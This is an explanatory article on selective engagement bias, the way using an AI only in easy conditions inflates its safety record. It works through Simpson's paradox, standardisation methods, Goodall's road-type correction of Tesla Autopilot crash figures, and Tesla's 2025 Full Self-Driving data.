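# Selective engagement bias when comparing AI and human performance records

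## How choosing when to use an AI distorts its record

Selective engagement bias is an error that arises when AI systems are compared with people who faced different conditions from the AI. For example, a driver uses a driver-assistance system on a dry, half-empty freeway and takes the wheel back in town, or a programmer gives an AI a small repair and writes the delicate part by hand. If someone later compares failure rates and finds that the AI's is lower, part of that gap may reflect how good the AI is, but the rest reflects the easier work it was given.

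The distortion can be large. In Tesla's reports, cars using Autopilot, the company's system for steering and speed control under a driver's supervision, had a crash rate 43% lower than Teslas under manual control. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found that the difference fell to 10% after correcting for freeway driving.

Engagement means that the AI is on, or is handling the case or task, rather than available but idle. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as miles driven, examinations read or tasks attempted. A rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, and the benchmark is the human rate used for comparison. The mix of conditions is how exposure is divided among kinds of condition, such as 90% freeway and 10% city street. A raw comparison compares overall rates without accounting for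 the mix.

Nobody has to cheat for the bias to appear. A driver who trusts the system only on easy roads is using it sensibly, and the better people become at spotting the moments when it would struggle, the better its record looks. Nor is the driver the only one who can do the selecting:

- The user may select from moment to moment. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, as Goodall points out, and both are riskier than holding a lane. Even a comparison of freeway miles alone could therefore favour the system.
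- The system may select by design. Some driver-assistance features do not work in rain or snow, and some medical AI offers a prediction on certain cases and none on the rest.
- The operator of a fleet chooses the streets. This can count against the AI: in earlier work Goodall found other vehicles hitting automated test cars from behind at five times the human rate, and put much of the difference down to the amount of city driving in the tests.
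- The person who submits cases to a study can select before any measurement begins, for instance by keeping back the jobs they would hate to do without the AI.

When an AI shows only some of its predictions, it may also affect the human record it is compared with. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians rated the difficulty of patient cases on a four-point scale. The average rating was 1.17 with no AI and 1.27 with an AI that showed only some of its predictions. The difference is small and the margins of error overlap slightly, but it suggests that clinicians find cases slightly harder with such a system than they would alone.

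### An invented example

Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on easy roads and 4 times per million miles on hard roads. An AI driver crashes 1.2 times per million miles on easy roads and 4.8 times on hard roads, so its crash rate is 20% higher on both. But the AI drives 90% of its miles on easy roads, while people drive only 40% of their miles on them.

| | Human drivers | AI |
|---|---|---|
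| Crashes per million miles, easy roads | 1 | 1.2 |
| Crashes per million miles, hard roads | 4 | 4.8 |
| Share of miles on easy roads | 40% | 90% |
| Overall rate, each on its own mix | 2.8 | 1.56 |
| Overall rate, both on the human mix | 2.8 | 3.36 |

A driver's overall crash rate is the average of its rates on each kind of road, weighted by the share of miles driven there. For the AI that is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.56 crashes per million miles, and for people it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, so the AI looks 44% safer in a raw comparison. If the AI drove the human mix of roads, its rate would be 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 3.36, which is 20% above the human rate because the AI's rate is 20% higher on each kind of road.

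The AI could avoid hard roads much less and still look safer than people. At these rates, its record matches theirs when 56% of its miles are easy and looks better above that share. Collecting more data would not correct this, because a hundred times as many miles with the same mix would again give the misleading figure of 1.56, with a smaller margin of error.

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that appears, vanishes or changes direction when the population is divided into groups. In *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, Bonovas and Piovani (2023) describe a comparison of two ways of removing kidney stones, open surgery and a less invasive method that uses a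 puncture in the skin. Open surgery succeeded more often with small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and with large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but the puncture method succeeded more often over all patients (82.6% against 78.0%). Of the 357 patients with small stones, 270 had the puncture method; of the 343 with large or multiple stones, 263 had open surgery. Like the AI in the invented example, the puncture method did worse on both kinds of case but better overall because most of its cases were easy.

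The AI can be worse on each kind of road and still look better overall only if its share of easy miles differs from the human drivers' share. The kind of road must also affect the rates a good deal. An overall rate always lies between the rates it averages, so the AI's must fall between 1.2 and 4.8 and the human drivers' between 1 and 4. These ranges overlap widely, and the mix of roads determines where in its range each overall rate falls. If the AI's rate on easy roads had been above 4, no choice of roads could have made it look better than people.

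The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations that put the chance of a full reversal at 3% or less, and adds that the practical value of this figure depends on the sampling assumptions behind it. The figure is little reassurance for AI records, because people who switch an AI on when the road is easy create the link between treatment and condition that a reversal needs. A full reversal is also only the extreme form of the bias. Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10% without changing sign, and most of the raw figure was still due to the roads.

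### Splitting the gap in two

One can work out exactly how much of a raw gap comes from the mix. Write c for a kind of condition, p(c) for the share of exposure in it, r(c) for the rate in it and R for the overall rate. The sign Σ means "add up over all the conditions". Then

R_AI − R_H = Σ p_AI(c) [r_AI(c) − r_H(c)] + Σ [p_AI(c) − p_H(c)] r_H(c)

The first sum is the difference in performance. It adds up the differences between the AI's and people's crash rates on each road, weighted by the share of its miles the AI drives there: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.26 crashes per million miles. The second sum is the difference in the mix of roads, 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.50. The two add up to −1.24, the raw gap between 1.56 and 2.8.

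The second sum is how much lower people's crash rate would be if they drove where the AI drives, and it contains no AI crash rates. On the AI's mix of roads, their rate would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 instead of 2.8. An AI exactly as good as the human drivers would therefore look 54% safer than they do, only because of the roads it drives on.

The total is fixed, but the split depends on the weights. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, describe a version that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed in 1955. It treats the two groups alike by averaging their mixes in the first sum and their rates in the second. In the example, it gives +0.41 for performance and −1.65 for mix. Both versions are valid, but the one above is easier to interpret because its first sum measures how many more crashes the AI has than people would have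 had on the same miles.

Safety claims more often come as ratios ("44% fewer crashes"), and the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen gave a version for ratios that multiplies the two parts instead of adding them. The raw ratio is 1.56 / 2.8 = 0.56. It is the product of 1.56 / 1.3 = 1.2, which compares the AI with people on the roads where the AI drives, and 1.3 / 2.8 = 0.46, which is the effect of the roads. Miettinen called the second factor the confounding risk ratio.

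### Difficulty as a confounder

A confounder is a factor that affects both whether the AI is engaged and how the case turns out. In driving, difficulty is a confounder. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from difficulty to engagement, because people switch the AI off when the road gets hard, and another runs from difficulty to outcome, because hard roads produce more crashes whoever is driving. A third arrow, from engagement to outcome, represents the effect worth measuring. A raw comparison mixes this effect with the link between engagement and outcome that runs through difficulty, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named a back-door path. Comparing miles of similar difficulty blocks that path.

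A comparison should not hold every factor equal. Suppose the AI keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than people do, and crashes less for that reason. Comparing only miles driven at equal distances would hide a real benefit, because following distance is part of how the AI works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a third factor is a confounder or a step between cause and effect, since both cases can produce identical tables. Telling them apart requires knowing how the factor came about.

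In medicine, the bias that arises when doctors choose a treatment according to the patient's condition is called confounding by indication. For example, doctors are more likely to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkiller, to patients already at risk of bleeding in the gut. Those patients bleed more often, so the drug can appear to be the cause, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. In intensive care, the sickest patients may get a treatment that others do not, so even a treatment with no effect could be associated with more deaths. The bias usually runs the other way with AI, which tends to get the easy cases, and this inflates its record. But if a radiologist consulted an AI only on baffling scans, its record would make it look worse than it is.

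Correcting for this is hard because the reason for the choice often goes unrecorded. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* attributes this difficulty to the clinician's expectation of how a particular patient will fare. Similarly, a driver may take back control because a truck ahead is weaving, but the log will show a dry freeway in daylight and no mention of the truck.

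### Stratification and standardisation

Stratification compares the AI and human rates separately within each kind of condition. In the invented example, this means reading only the first two rows of the table. Stratification is the most transparent correction available, and it shows whether the AI does relatively better in some conditions than in others, which no overall figure shows. Its drawback is that each comparison uses only part of the data.

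Standardisation then combines the separate rates using a common mix of conditions, so that the two overall rates can be compared. Keiding and Clayton date its use for comparing districts to January 1844, when the actuary F. G. P. Neison answered a paper by Edwin Chadwick that had compared the average age at death in different places without accounting for the ages of their inhabitants. Neison proposed two methods, both still used. Direct standardisation applies the AI's rate in each condition to the human mix, which gives 3.36 in the example. Indirect standardisation applies the human rates to the AI's mix to estimate how many crashes people would have on those roads, 1.3 per million miles, and compares this with the AI's actual 1.56.

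The indirect method requires less data. It uses the AI's total number of failures and its exposure in each condition, but not the number of failures in each condition. This helps when a company publishes only the total number of failures.

Either method corrects only for the conditions that somebody thought to separate. The Danish statistician Harald Westergaard gave an example in 1882, which Keiding and Clayton reproduce. His figures for 1815 to 1870 recorded 341 deaths among Danish doctors. National death rates for men of the same ages predicted 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy occupation. Separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside predicted 392, which made it look like a healthy one. Doctors had spent about four-fifths of those years in Copenhagen and the towns, where death rates were higher. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further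 division no longer changes the result.

That advice becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 cells, most of which would be empty in any real study. Statisticians therefore turned to regression models and later to the propensity score, which combines many factors into a single estimate of the probability that a given case went to the AI. None of these methods can adjust for unrecorded factors.

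### Where the AI works now, and everywhere else

The question "Is the AI safer than people?" can mean two things. A driver deciding whether to switch the system on for the usual freeway trip needs to know how the AI does where people now use it, compared with how people would have done on the same work. A government thinking of replacing human drivers needs to know how the AI would do everywhere, including the hard cases that people now handle.

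The two kinds of standardisation correspond closely to the two questions. Indirect standardisation takes the AI's own mix as its target, and statisticians call the resulting difference the average treatment effect among the treated. The University of Washington's *Modern Statistical Learning Methods for Observational Biomedical Data* writes this effect as the difference within each condition, weighted by the mix of those who had the treatment. This is the first sum of the decomposition above. Direct standardisation takes the human mix as its target. Strictly, "everywhere" includes the AI's present work too, but the human mix is close to the overall mix where people still do nearly all of the work.

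In the invented example the ratio is 1.2 on either mix, because the AI is 20% worse on both kinds of road. A real system's ratio could differ between them. If the AI's rates were instead 0.7 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 5 on hard ones, it would crash 1.13 times per million miles on its own mix, where people would crash 1.3 times, a 13% improvement. On the human mix it would crash 3.28 times to their 2.8, which is 17% worse. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to quote the 13% improvement as the result for the human mix, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it. Kitagawa warned that no single summary figure can replace a detailed comparison of the separate rates.

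Answering the second question also requires more evidence. Two groups can be compared in a condition only if both have worked in it, which statisticians call overlap or positivity. The first question requires only that people have worked wherever the AI works, which is nearly always true. The second also requires that the AI has worked wherever people do.

Suppose the AI had never driven on a hard road. We could still answer the first question by comparing its rate on easy roads, 1.2, with the human rate of 1. But we couldn't answer the second without knowing the AI's rate on hard roads. If that rate were 3, the AI's rate on the human mix would be 2.28 and it would be safer than people. If it were 8, the AI's rate on the human mix would be 5.28 and it would be nearly twice as dangerous as people. The crash record is equally consistent with both rates. According to *A framework for causal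 inference* (2020), there is no point in estimating an effect for the whole population in such a case, because the estimate would rest purely on extrapolation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish a lack of overlap that comes from the way the world is arranged from one that arises by chance in a limited sample. A system that refuses to start in snow has the first kind of problem, and more driving will not fix it. The second kind is milder but can still badly distort the estimate. Suppose the AI has driven 10 million miles, of which 10,000 were on hard roads. At its true rate of 4.8 crashes per million hard miles, it would most likely have had no crash on those roads, and its estimated rate on the human mix of roads would be about 0.5 per million. One unlucky crash would raise that estimate to about 60, because the 10,000 hard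 miles stand in for 60% of all driving.

The usual advice is to compare only where both groups have a reasonable amount of experience, and to acknowledge that this changes the question. An analyst who drops the hard roads can say something reliable about easy ones, but the result does not apply to the hard roads, which may be the ones where people had switched the AI off.

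## Tesla's Autopilot crash reports and the correction for road type

In October 2018 Tesla began publishing a safety report every quarter. Autopilot is driver assistance at Level 2 on the industry's scale, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The first report gave one crash or near miss per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million miles with it off, according to Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal*. The report was one page long and gave no details of the collisions, as infonews.ca's *Tesla releases first quarterly safety report* noted.

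Until early 2021 Tesla reported crash figures separately for three kinds of driving: with Autopilot, without Autopilot but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and with neither. For the first quarter of 2021 it gave 4.19 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 2.05 million with the safety features alone (reproduced in Electrek, 2021). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the safety features alone cut crashes in half and that Autopilot, when active, "cuts crashes in half again" (Drive Tesla Canada, 2021). InsideEVs warned at the time that the categories could not be compared because the driving in each might be very different.

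Tesla did not publish crash counts, mileages or a breakdown by road type. It said it counted any crash in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and that this includes nearly every crash at about 12 mph or more. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes Tesla's explanation in full.

### The missing numbers and where Goodall found them

Stratification needs a separate crash rate for each type of road, but Tesla reported only one overall rate for each kind of driving. Goodall compared Autopilot with the safety-features-only category, which he treated as manual driving. He used data from other sources for the share of each that took place on freeways and for how much more often cars crash on other roads.

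The freeway shares came from an unpublished 2018 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. The cars drove 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall counted as freeways.

The crash ratio came from SHRP 2, a study that recorded about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After reweighting to match the ages of licensed drivers, the rate of severe or police-reportable crashes was 386 per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, which is 2.01 times as high. SHRP 2 also supplied the common road mix used for standardisation, with 28% of miles on freeways and 72% on other roads.

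### The first quarter of 2021 by hand

One crash per 4.19 million miles is 23.9 per 100 million, and one per 2.05 million is 48.8. Write f for Autopilot's crash rate on freeways. If cars crash 2.01 times as often elsewhere, Autopilot's overall rate is

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 1.071f = 23.9

so f is 22.3 crashes per 100 million freeway miles, and the rate on other roads is 44.9. On the national mix Autopilot would have 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6.

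Manual driving works the same way, with m for its freeway rate:

0.30 × m + 0.70 × 2.01m = 1.707m = 48.8

This gives 28.6 on freeways, 57.5 elsewhere and 49.4 on the national mix (Goodall's table has 49.5 because of rounding). The manual rate barely changes because 30% of manual driving was on freeways, close to the national 28%. Autopilot's rate rises by more than half, and its advantage for the quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%.

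That 22% is the same on freeways, on other roads and on any mix of the two, because the calculation uses the ratio of 2.01 for both kinds of driving. The national mix therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving 1.07 / 1.71 = 0.63. This is the effect of the roads alone, or Miettinen's confounding risk ratio for this case. A system that had no effect on safety would have appeared 37% safer in Tesla's reports.

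### Eleven quarters

Goodall repeated the calculation for every report from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021. The rates below are in crashes per 100 million miles.

| Quarter | Autopilot, reported | Manual, reported | Autopilot, corrected | Manual, corrected | Autopilot against manual, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 29.9 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 52.8 | −8% |
| Q4 2018 | 34.4 | 63.3 | 55.5 | 64.2 | −14% |
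| Q1 2019 | 34.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 57.6 | −2% |
| Q2 2019 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 46.3 | +7% |
| Q3 2019 | 23.0 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.6 | −1% |
| Q4 2019 | 32.6 | 47.6 | 52.6 | 48.3 | +9% |
| Q1 2020 | 21.4 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 51.0 | −32% |
| Q2 2020 | 22.1 | 44.1 | 35.7 | 44.7 | −20% |
| Q3 2020 | 21.8 | 41.3 | 35.2 | 41.9 | −16% |
| Q4 2020 | 29.0 | 48.8 | 46.8 | 49.5 | −5% |
| Q1 2021 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 49.5 | −22% |

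Correcting for road type reduces Autopilot's average quarterly advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot does worse than manual driving. Nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from 2020 and after. It averages about 2% over the first six quarters and 19% over the last five.

Autopilot may have improved, but the change also coincided with the pandemic, which changed how much and where people drove. Goodall applied the road shares from early 2018 to every quarter, so any later shift in those shares would appear in the table as a change in safety.

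Some of the movement is probably due to chance, but nobody outside Tesla can tell how much without crash counts. If Autopilot covered 300 million miles in a quarter, a rate of 24 crashes per 100 million miles would mean 72 crashes. Chance alone could easily change that number by about 10%, and occasionally by about 25%.

### An earlier correction based on deaths

Brad Templeton, a Tesla owner writing for Forbes, had tried the same kind of correction. In *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot* (2020), he used figures an MIT researcher had just presented at a conference, which put 94% of Autopilot miles and 40% of manual miles on freeways. He assumed three times as many crashes per mile off freeways, and estimated that in the last quarter of 2019 Teslas went about 30% further between freeway crashes in manual driving than on Autopilot. His *New Chart of Tesla Autopilot Safety record*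 (2020), published that October, showed the two roughly even in the third quarter of 2020, while Autopilot looked moderately riskier in most earlier quarters.

He said he based his ratio of three on deaths because he could not find good figures for all crashes and Tesla had declined his requests for a breakdown by road type. Deaths are a poor weight here because a death rate combines how often cars crash with how often a crash kills, and the latter depends heavily on speed. Goodall cites a rule that severity rises with the fourth power of speed, so doubling the speed multiplies severity by 16. Freeways therefore look more dangerous in death statistics than they would in a count of crashes.

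By that argument, the ratio for ordinary crashes should be higher than three, as Templeton expected. In SHRP 2 it is 3.4 for all crashes, but only 2.01 for the more serious ones that Goodall used. Templeton also tried a ratio of 2.3 and found that Autopilot did 15–20% better in 2020.

### How much depends on the 2.01

With Goodall's road shares, Autopilot's average advantage disappears at a ratio of about 2.3. Small changes in this borrowed ratio can therefore reverse the conclusion, and SHRP 2 gives very different ratios for different kinds of crash. The last column of the table below applies each ratio to Tesla's eleven quarters.

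| Crashes counted in SHRP 2 | Rate off freeways ÷ rate on freeways | Autopilot's average rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| Severe, including airbag crashes | 1.8 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| All crashes | 3.4 | 30% higher |
| Minor crashes only | 4.3 | 53% higher |

Goodall chose the third row as the closest match to Tesla's definition, but there is reason to doubt the match. Drivers in SHRP 2 had 668 crashes of that kind per 100 million miles, while Tesla reported about 49 for manual driving. Newer cars and more careful owners might explain part of that gap, but hardly all of a 14-fold difference. Tesla's figure is much closer to the SHRP 2 rate for airbag crashes, which was 27 per 100 million miles, and freeways were no safer than other roads for airbag crashes.

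If Tesla was mostly counting crashes of that severity, Goodall corrected too much. But the airbag ratio is very weak evidence. SHRP 2 has about 35 million miles after reweighting, so a rate of 27 means about nine crashes, about three of them on freeways. One crash more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

Goodall acknowledged that the definitions were unlikely to match perfectly, so he did not directly compare Tesla's rates with national ones. His correction shows that road type could account for most of the gap Tesla reported. Measuring its actual share would require Tesla's own crash data broken down by road type.

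### Where drivers used early driver assistance

The road shares are more reliable, although they come from a small sample. MIT collected much of the data in and around Boston and recruited some of the Tesla owners through online forums. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objected that enthusiasts from such forums are unlikely to be typical drivers. Speed limits are also an imperfect stand-in for road type, since some roads with a 55 mph limit have junctions and traffic lights.

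Studies of other cars also found that drivers used these systems mostly on freeways. Goodall reports that 99% of the miles Cadillac CT6 drivers covered using Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system, were on freeways. The share was 93% when miles using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but does not steer, were included. For comparable features in Range Rover and Volvo cars, it was between 81% and 93%.

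The Range Rover and Volvo figures come from *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation* (Reagan, Hu and colleagues, 2019), for which volunteers borrowed the cars for four weeks. *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Range Rover drivers in this study had adaptive cruise control on for 40% of their freeway miles and 7% of their miles on other main roads. Volvo drivers with the updated software used Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for 20% of their freeway miles and 11% of their miles on other main roads. Use varied widely between drivers, and one Volvo driver used Pilot Assist for 30% of miles on other main roads.

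*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2018) reported that drivers in the MIT data covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a study of 120 drivers, found a similar share, 32%, with both steering and speed control active. Combined with Goodall's road shares, the MIT figure implies that Autopilot was on for roughly 62% of freeway miles and 5% of other miles. There was therefore ample overlap between Autopilot and manual driving on freeways, but little on other roads.

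The share of manual driving on freeways is less certain than the share of Autopilot driving there. Templeton used 40% for manual driving and Goodall used 30%, though both figures came from the same research group. Using Templeton's shares for both kinds of driving in Goodall's calculation would raise the average advantage from 10% to about 14%. This change is about as large as the one from using the ratio for severe crashes alone, and far smaller than the one from using the ratio for airbag crashes or for minor crashes.

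Even accurate figures for the share of driving on each type of road would not account for differences within a type. Goodall assumed that cars on the same type of road faced the same risk, which would be wrong if, for example, drivers met more congestion with Autopilot on than with it off.

### What one ratio for both modes conceals

Autopilot's crash rate of 44.9 off freeways is the freeway estimate multiplied by 2.01, not a measurement. A system that was good on freeways and bad elsewhere would get the same two estimates as one that was moderately good everywhere, if both had an overall rate of 23.9.

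Suppose Autopilot crashed five times as often per mile off freeways as on them. Its rates would be 18.7 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 93 elsewhere, which still average 23.9 on the mix of roads where Autopilot was used. Its crash rate would be about 35% lower than that of manual driving on freeways and about 60% higher elsewhere. On the national mix of roads, Autopilot would have 72 crashes per 100 million miles, against 49 for manual driving. Tesla's report for the quarter is as consistent with these rates as with Goodall's figure of 38.6.

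The problem is much smaller for the roads where people used the system. Indirect standardisation, which applies the manual crash rates to Autopilot's mix of roads, gives 0.93 × 28.6 + 0.07 × 57.5 = 30.6 expected crashes per 100 million miles. Autopilot had 23.9, which is again 22% lower. This method assumes nothing about how Autopilot's crashes divide between road types, and it assumes the ratio of 2.01 holds only for Tesla drivers in manual mode. Goodall's result is therefore better evidence about Autopilot as drivers used it, almost always on freeways, than about what would happen if they used it everywhere.

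### The ages of the drivers

Goodall made a separate correction for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 47.5% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed drivers nationally. Only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% nationally. Drivers under 25 had more than twice the average crash rate in SHRP 2, so Tesla owners as a group should crash less than the public whatever they drive. Reweighting to match the national age distribution raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%.

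This correction raises both rates by the same proportion, because the survey covered owners in general and could not separate frequent Autopilot users from those who seldom used it. It therefore affects the comparison of Teslas with other cars but not the comparison of Autopilot with manual driving. The data do not show whether older owners used Autopilot more or less than younger ones.

### Tesla's revisions

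These results describe Autopilot between 2018 and early 2021, and Tesla has since changed the figures behind them. From the second quarter of 2021, Tesla used only two categories, with and without Autopilot. In January 2023 it revised all the earlier quarters to use the same categories, saying it had found duplicate records and events in which no restraint had deployed. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new figures. Autopilot's rate for the first quarter of 2021 fell from 23.9 to 21.6, and the average reduction across all the quarters compared was 3.6%.

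The manual figures changed far more. Tesla's new rate for all driving without Autopilot in that quarter was 101.6, about double the 48.8 used in the calculation above. It almost equals the old rate for driving without any active safety features, 102.2. If we divide by the same 0.63, Autopilot comes out about 66% ahead for the quarter instead of 22%, so the choice of benchmark matters even more than the correction for road type.

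Goodall, who has been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, found the new benchmark hard to explain. Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and an inspection of cars of various makes at service departments had found that 93% of front crash prevention systems were on. Most manual miles should therefore fall in the old category with safety features, and the combined rate should be close to that category's 48.8. For the second quarter of 2020, one of the few in which the new rate fell between the two old ones, he calculated that 86% of manual miles must have been driven without the features.

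He ruled out the possibility that Tesla had counted the features as on only when all of them were running. One works only below 10 mph and another only above 40, so the category would have contained no crashes, but Tesla had reported some. Tesla may have used some other threshold or left data out. Without Tesla's definitions, one cannot tell whether 48.8 or 101.6 is the better benchmark for a driver deciding whether to switch Autopilot on.

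Tesla has continued to rely on the raw comparison. Its *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) called the company's safety data "incontrovertible". For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported 6.36 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 993,000 without, according to Collision Repair Mag. Goodall's road shares cannot correct those figures, because both the software and its use have changed since 2018. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that miles off highways had reached 42% of the total in Tesla's separate reports on Full Self-Driving, its newer system for city streets as well as freeways.

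## Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) figures, 2025 and 2026

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can change lanes and make turns in town as well as on freeways, but despite its name it is a Level 2 system like Autopilot. In November 2025 Tesla published a safety report on FSD. Cars with FSD engaged went 5.1 million miles per major collision, meaning one that set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the average American vehicle went 699,000. Tesla advertised this as seven times fewer major collisions. Teslas driven manually with active safety features went 2.3 million miles per major collision, according to the same report.

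### How seven became two

Dividing 5.1 million by 699,000 gives 7.3, but dividing it by 2.3 million gives only 2.2. The ratio is lower entirely because the second calculation compares Teslas with Teslas, not because of selective engagement. The sevenfold figure would be just as inflated if every owner used FSD for every mile.

A Reuters examination in May 2026 found two main faults in the American benchmark. First, Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles are 12.8, and most makers added features such as automatic emergency braking in the years between. Second, Tesla counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed, but the federal figure covered crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow truck, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag.

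Tesla could have counted only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, because the same federal data record airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former government crash statistician, did this for Reuters. He used an earlier version of the claim, which included Autopilot and put Teslas at ten times the average distance between crashes. The figure fell to about three times. He warned that even this was not FSD's real advantage, because the comparison's other faults remained.

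If a similar factor applies to the November figures, the average American vehicle goes a little over 2 million miles between airbag crashes, about as far as a Tesla under manual control. The type of crash would then explain nearly all of the drop from 7.3 to 2.2, and the age of the cars would explain little. However, Benedetti's factor is rounded and comes from a different set of Tesla miles.

Tesla says it chose the towed-vehicle data as the closest match in severity, since about 72% of crashes in a broader federal sample damaged only property. Neither federal source breaks down its figures by road type the way Tesla does, so the company divided the American average between highways and other roads using the proportions from its own manually driven fleet. It estimated the American rate of minor collisions the same way, so neither the road-type comparisons nor the minor-collision comparisons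 add information about American drivers.

### The figures by class of road

Tesla gave European regulators much fuller data in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its request for exemptions from European rules. The dashboard lists crashes and miles in North America from January to October 2025 for four classes of road. These are highways (limited access, no pedestrians), arterials (main through roads), urban collectors (the busier streets within a town) and local access roads (mostly residential). Because each class has its own counts, analysts don't need to borrow a ratio from another study, as Goodall had to for Autopilot.

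The table gives major collisions per million miles. The incidence rate ratio (IRR) is FSD's rate divided by the manual rate, and "manual" means Teslas with active safety features.

| Class of road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual rate | FSD rate | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.50 |
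| Local access | 11% | 4% | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.60 |
| All roads, each on its own mix | | | 0.507 | 0.200 | 0.39 |
| All roads, both on the manual mix | | | 0.507 | 0.262 | 0.52 |

The last two rows are not Tesla's but follow from its counts. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles and manual driving had 12,668 in 24,990 million, so in a raw comparison FSD's rate is 61% lower. Direct standardisation applies FSD's four rates to the manual mix:

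0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 = 0.262

This is 48% below the manual rate. Indirect standardisation gives nearly the same result. At manual rates, there would have been about 753 major collisions on the miles that FSD drove, and FSD had 382, a ratio of 0.51. Chance could move that ratio by about 10% either way. For minor collisions, which change a car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off a restraint, the ratio rises from 0.39 to 0.48.

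The mix of roads would have made a system with no effect on safety look 22% safer here, compared with 37% for Autopilot. The correction is smaller because people drive in town with FSD far more than they did with Autopilot. If the November figures need the same correction, their ratio of 2.2 becomes about 1.7. This estimate is rough because the dashboard's manual rate works out to one collision per 2.0 million miles instead of 2.3 million, so the two sets of figures must cover somewhat different driving.

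### Easy miles on the same class of road

Tesla says its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or situational complexity, such as merging in heavy traffic. It also says that these factors could influence when drivers engage FSD, and that the results are associations, not causal estimates.

The Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman had made the same objection in *New Tesla FSD safety data* in November 2025, under the heading "easy miles". He gave the example of sun glare, in which FSD reportedly switches itself off. Glare also makes driving harder for people, so the dangerous minutes are counted as manual driving. He also noted that Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles came to only about 2,200 for each equipped car in the United States. Most owners evidently used it for a small part of their driving or not at all, which leaves a lot of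 room for selection. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes drivers who now use it so much that little room for selection remains.

Tesla responds to criticism of its benchmarks by arguing that comparing cars within its own fleet is the "most direct and statistically valid" method, because the company measures both groups with the same equipment. This addresses the criticism about towed vehicles well and largely addresses the one about old cars, but it does not address Koopman's objection, because the same driver in the same car can still switch FSD off when heavy rain starts.

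The FSD miles all come from cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's on-board computer, but Tesla describes no such limit on the manual miles in its collision study, so the two groups of cars are not quite the same. FSD accounts for only about 7% of the miles in the comparison, so people who never use it probably drove many of the manual miles. Koopman suggested that those who pay for FSD may be older, richer and safer drivers to begin with.

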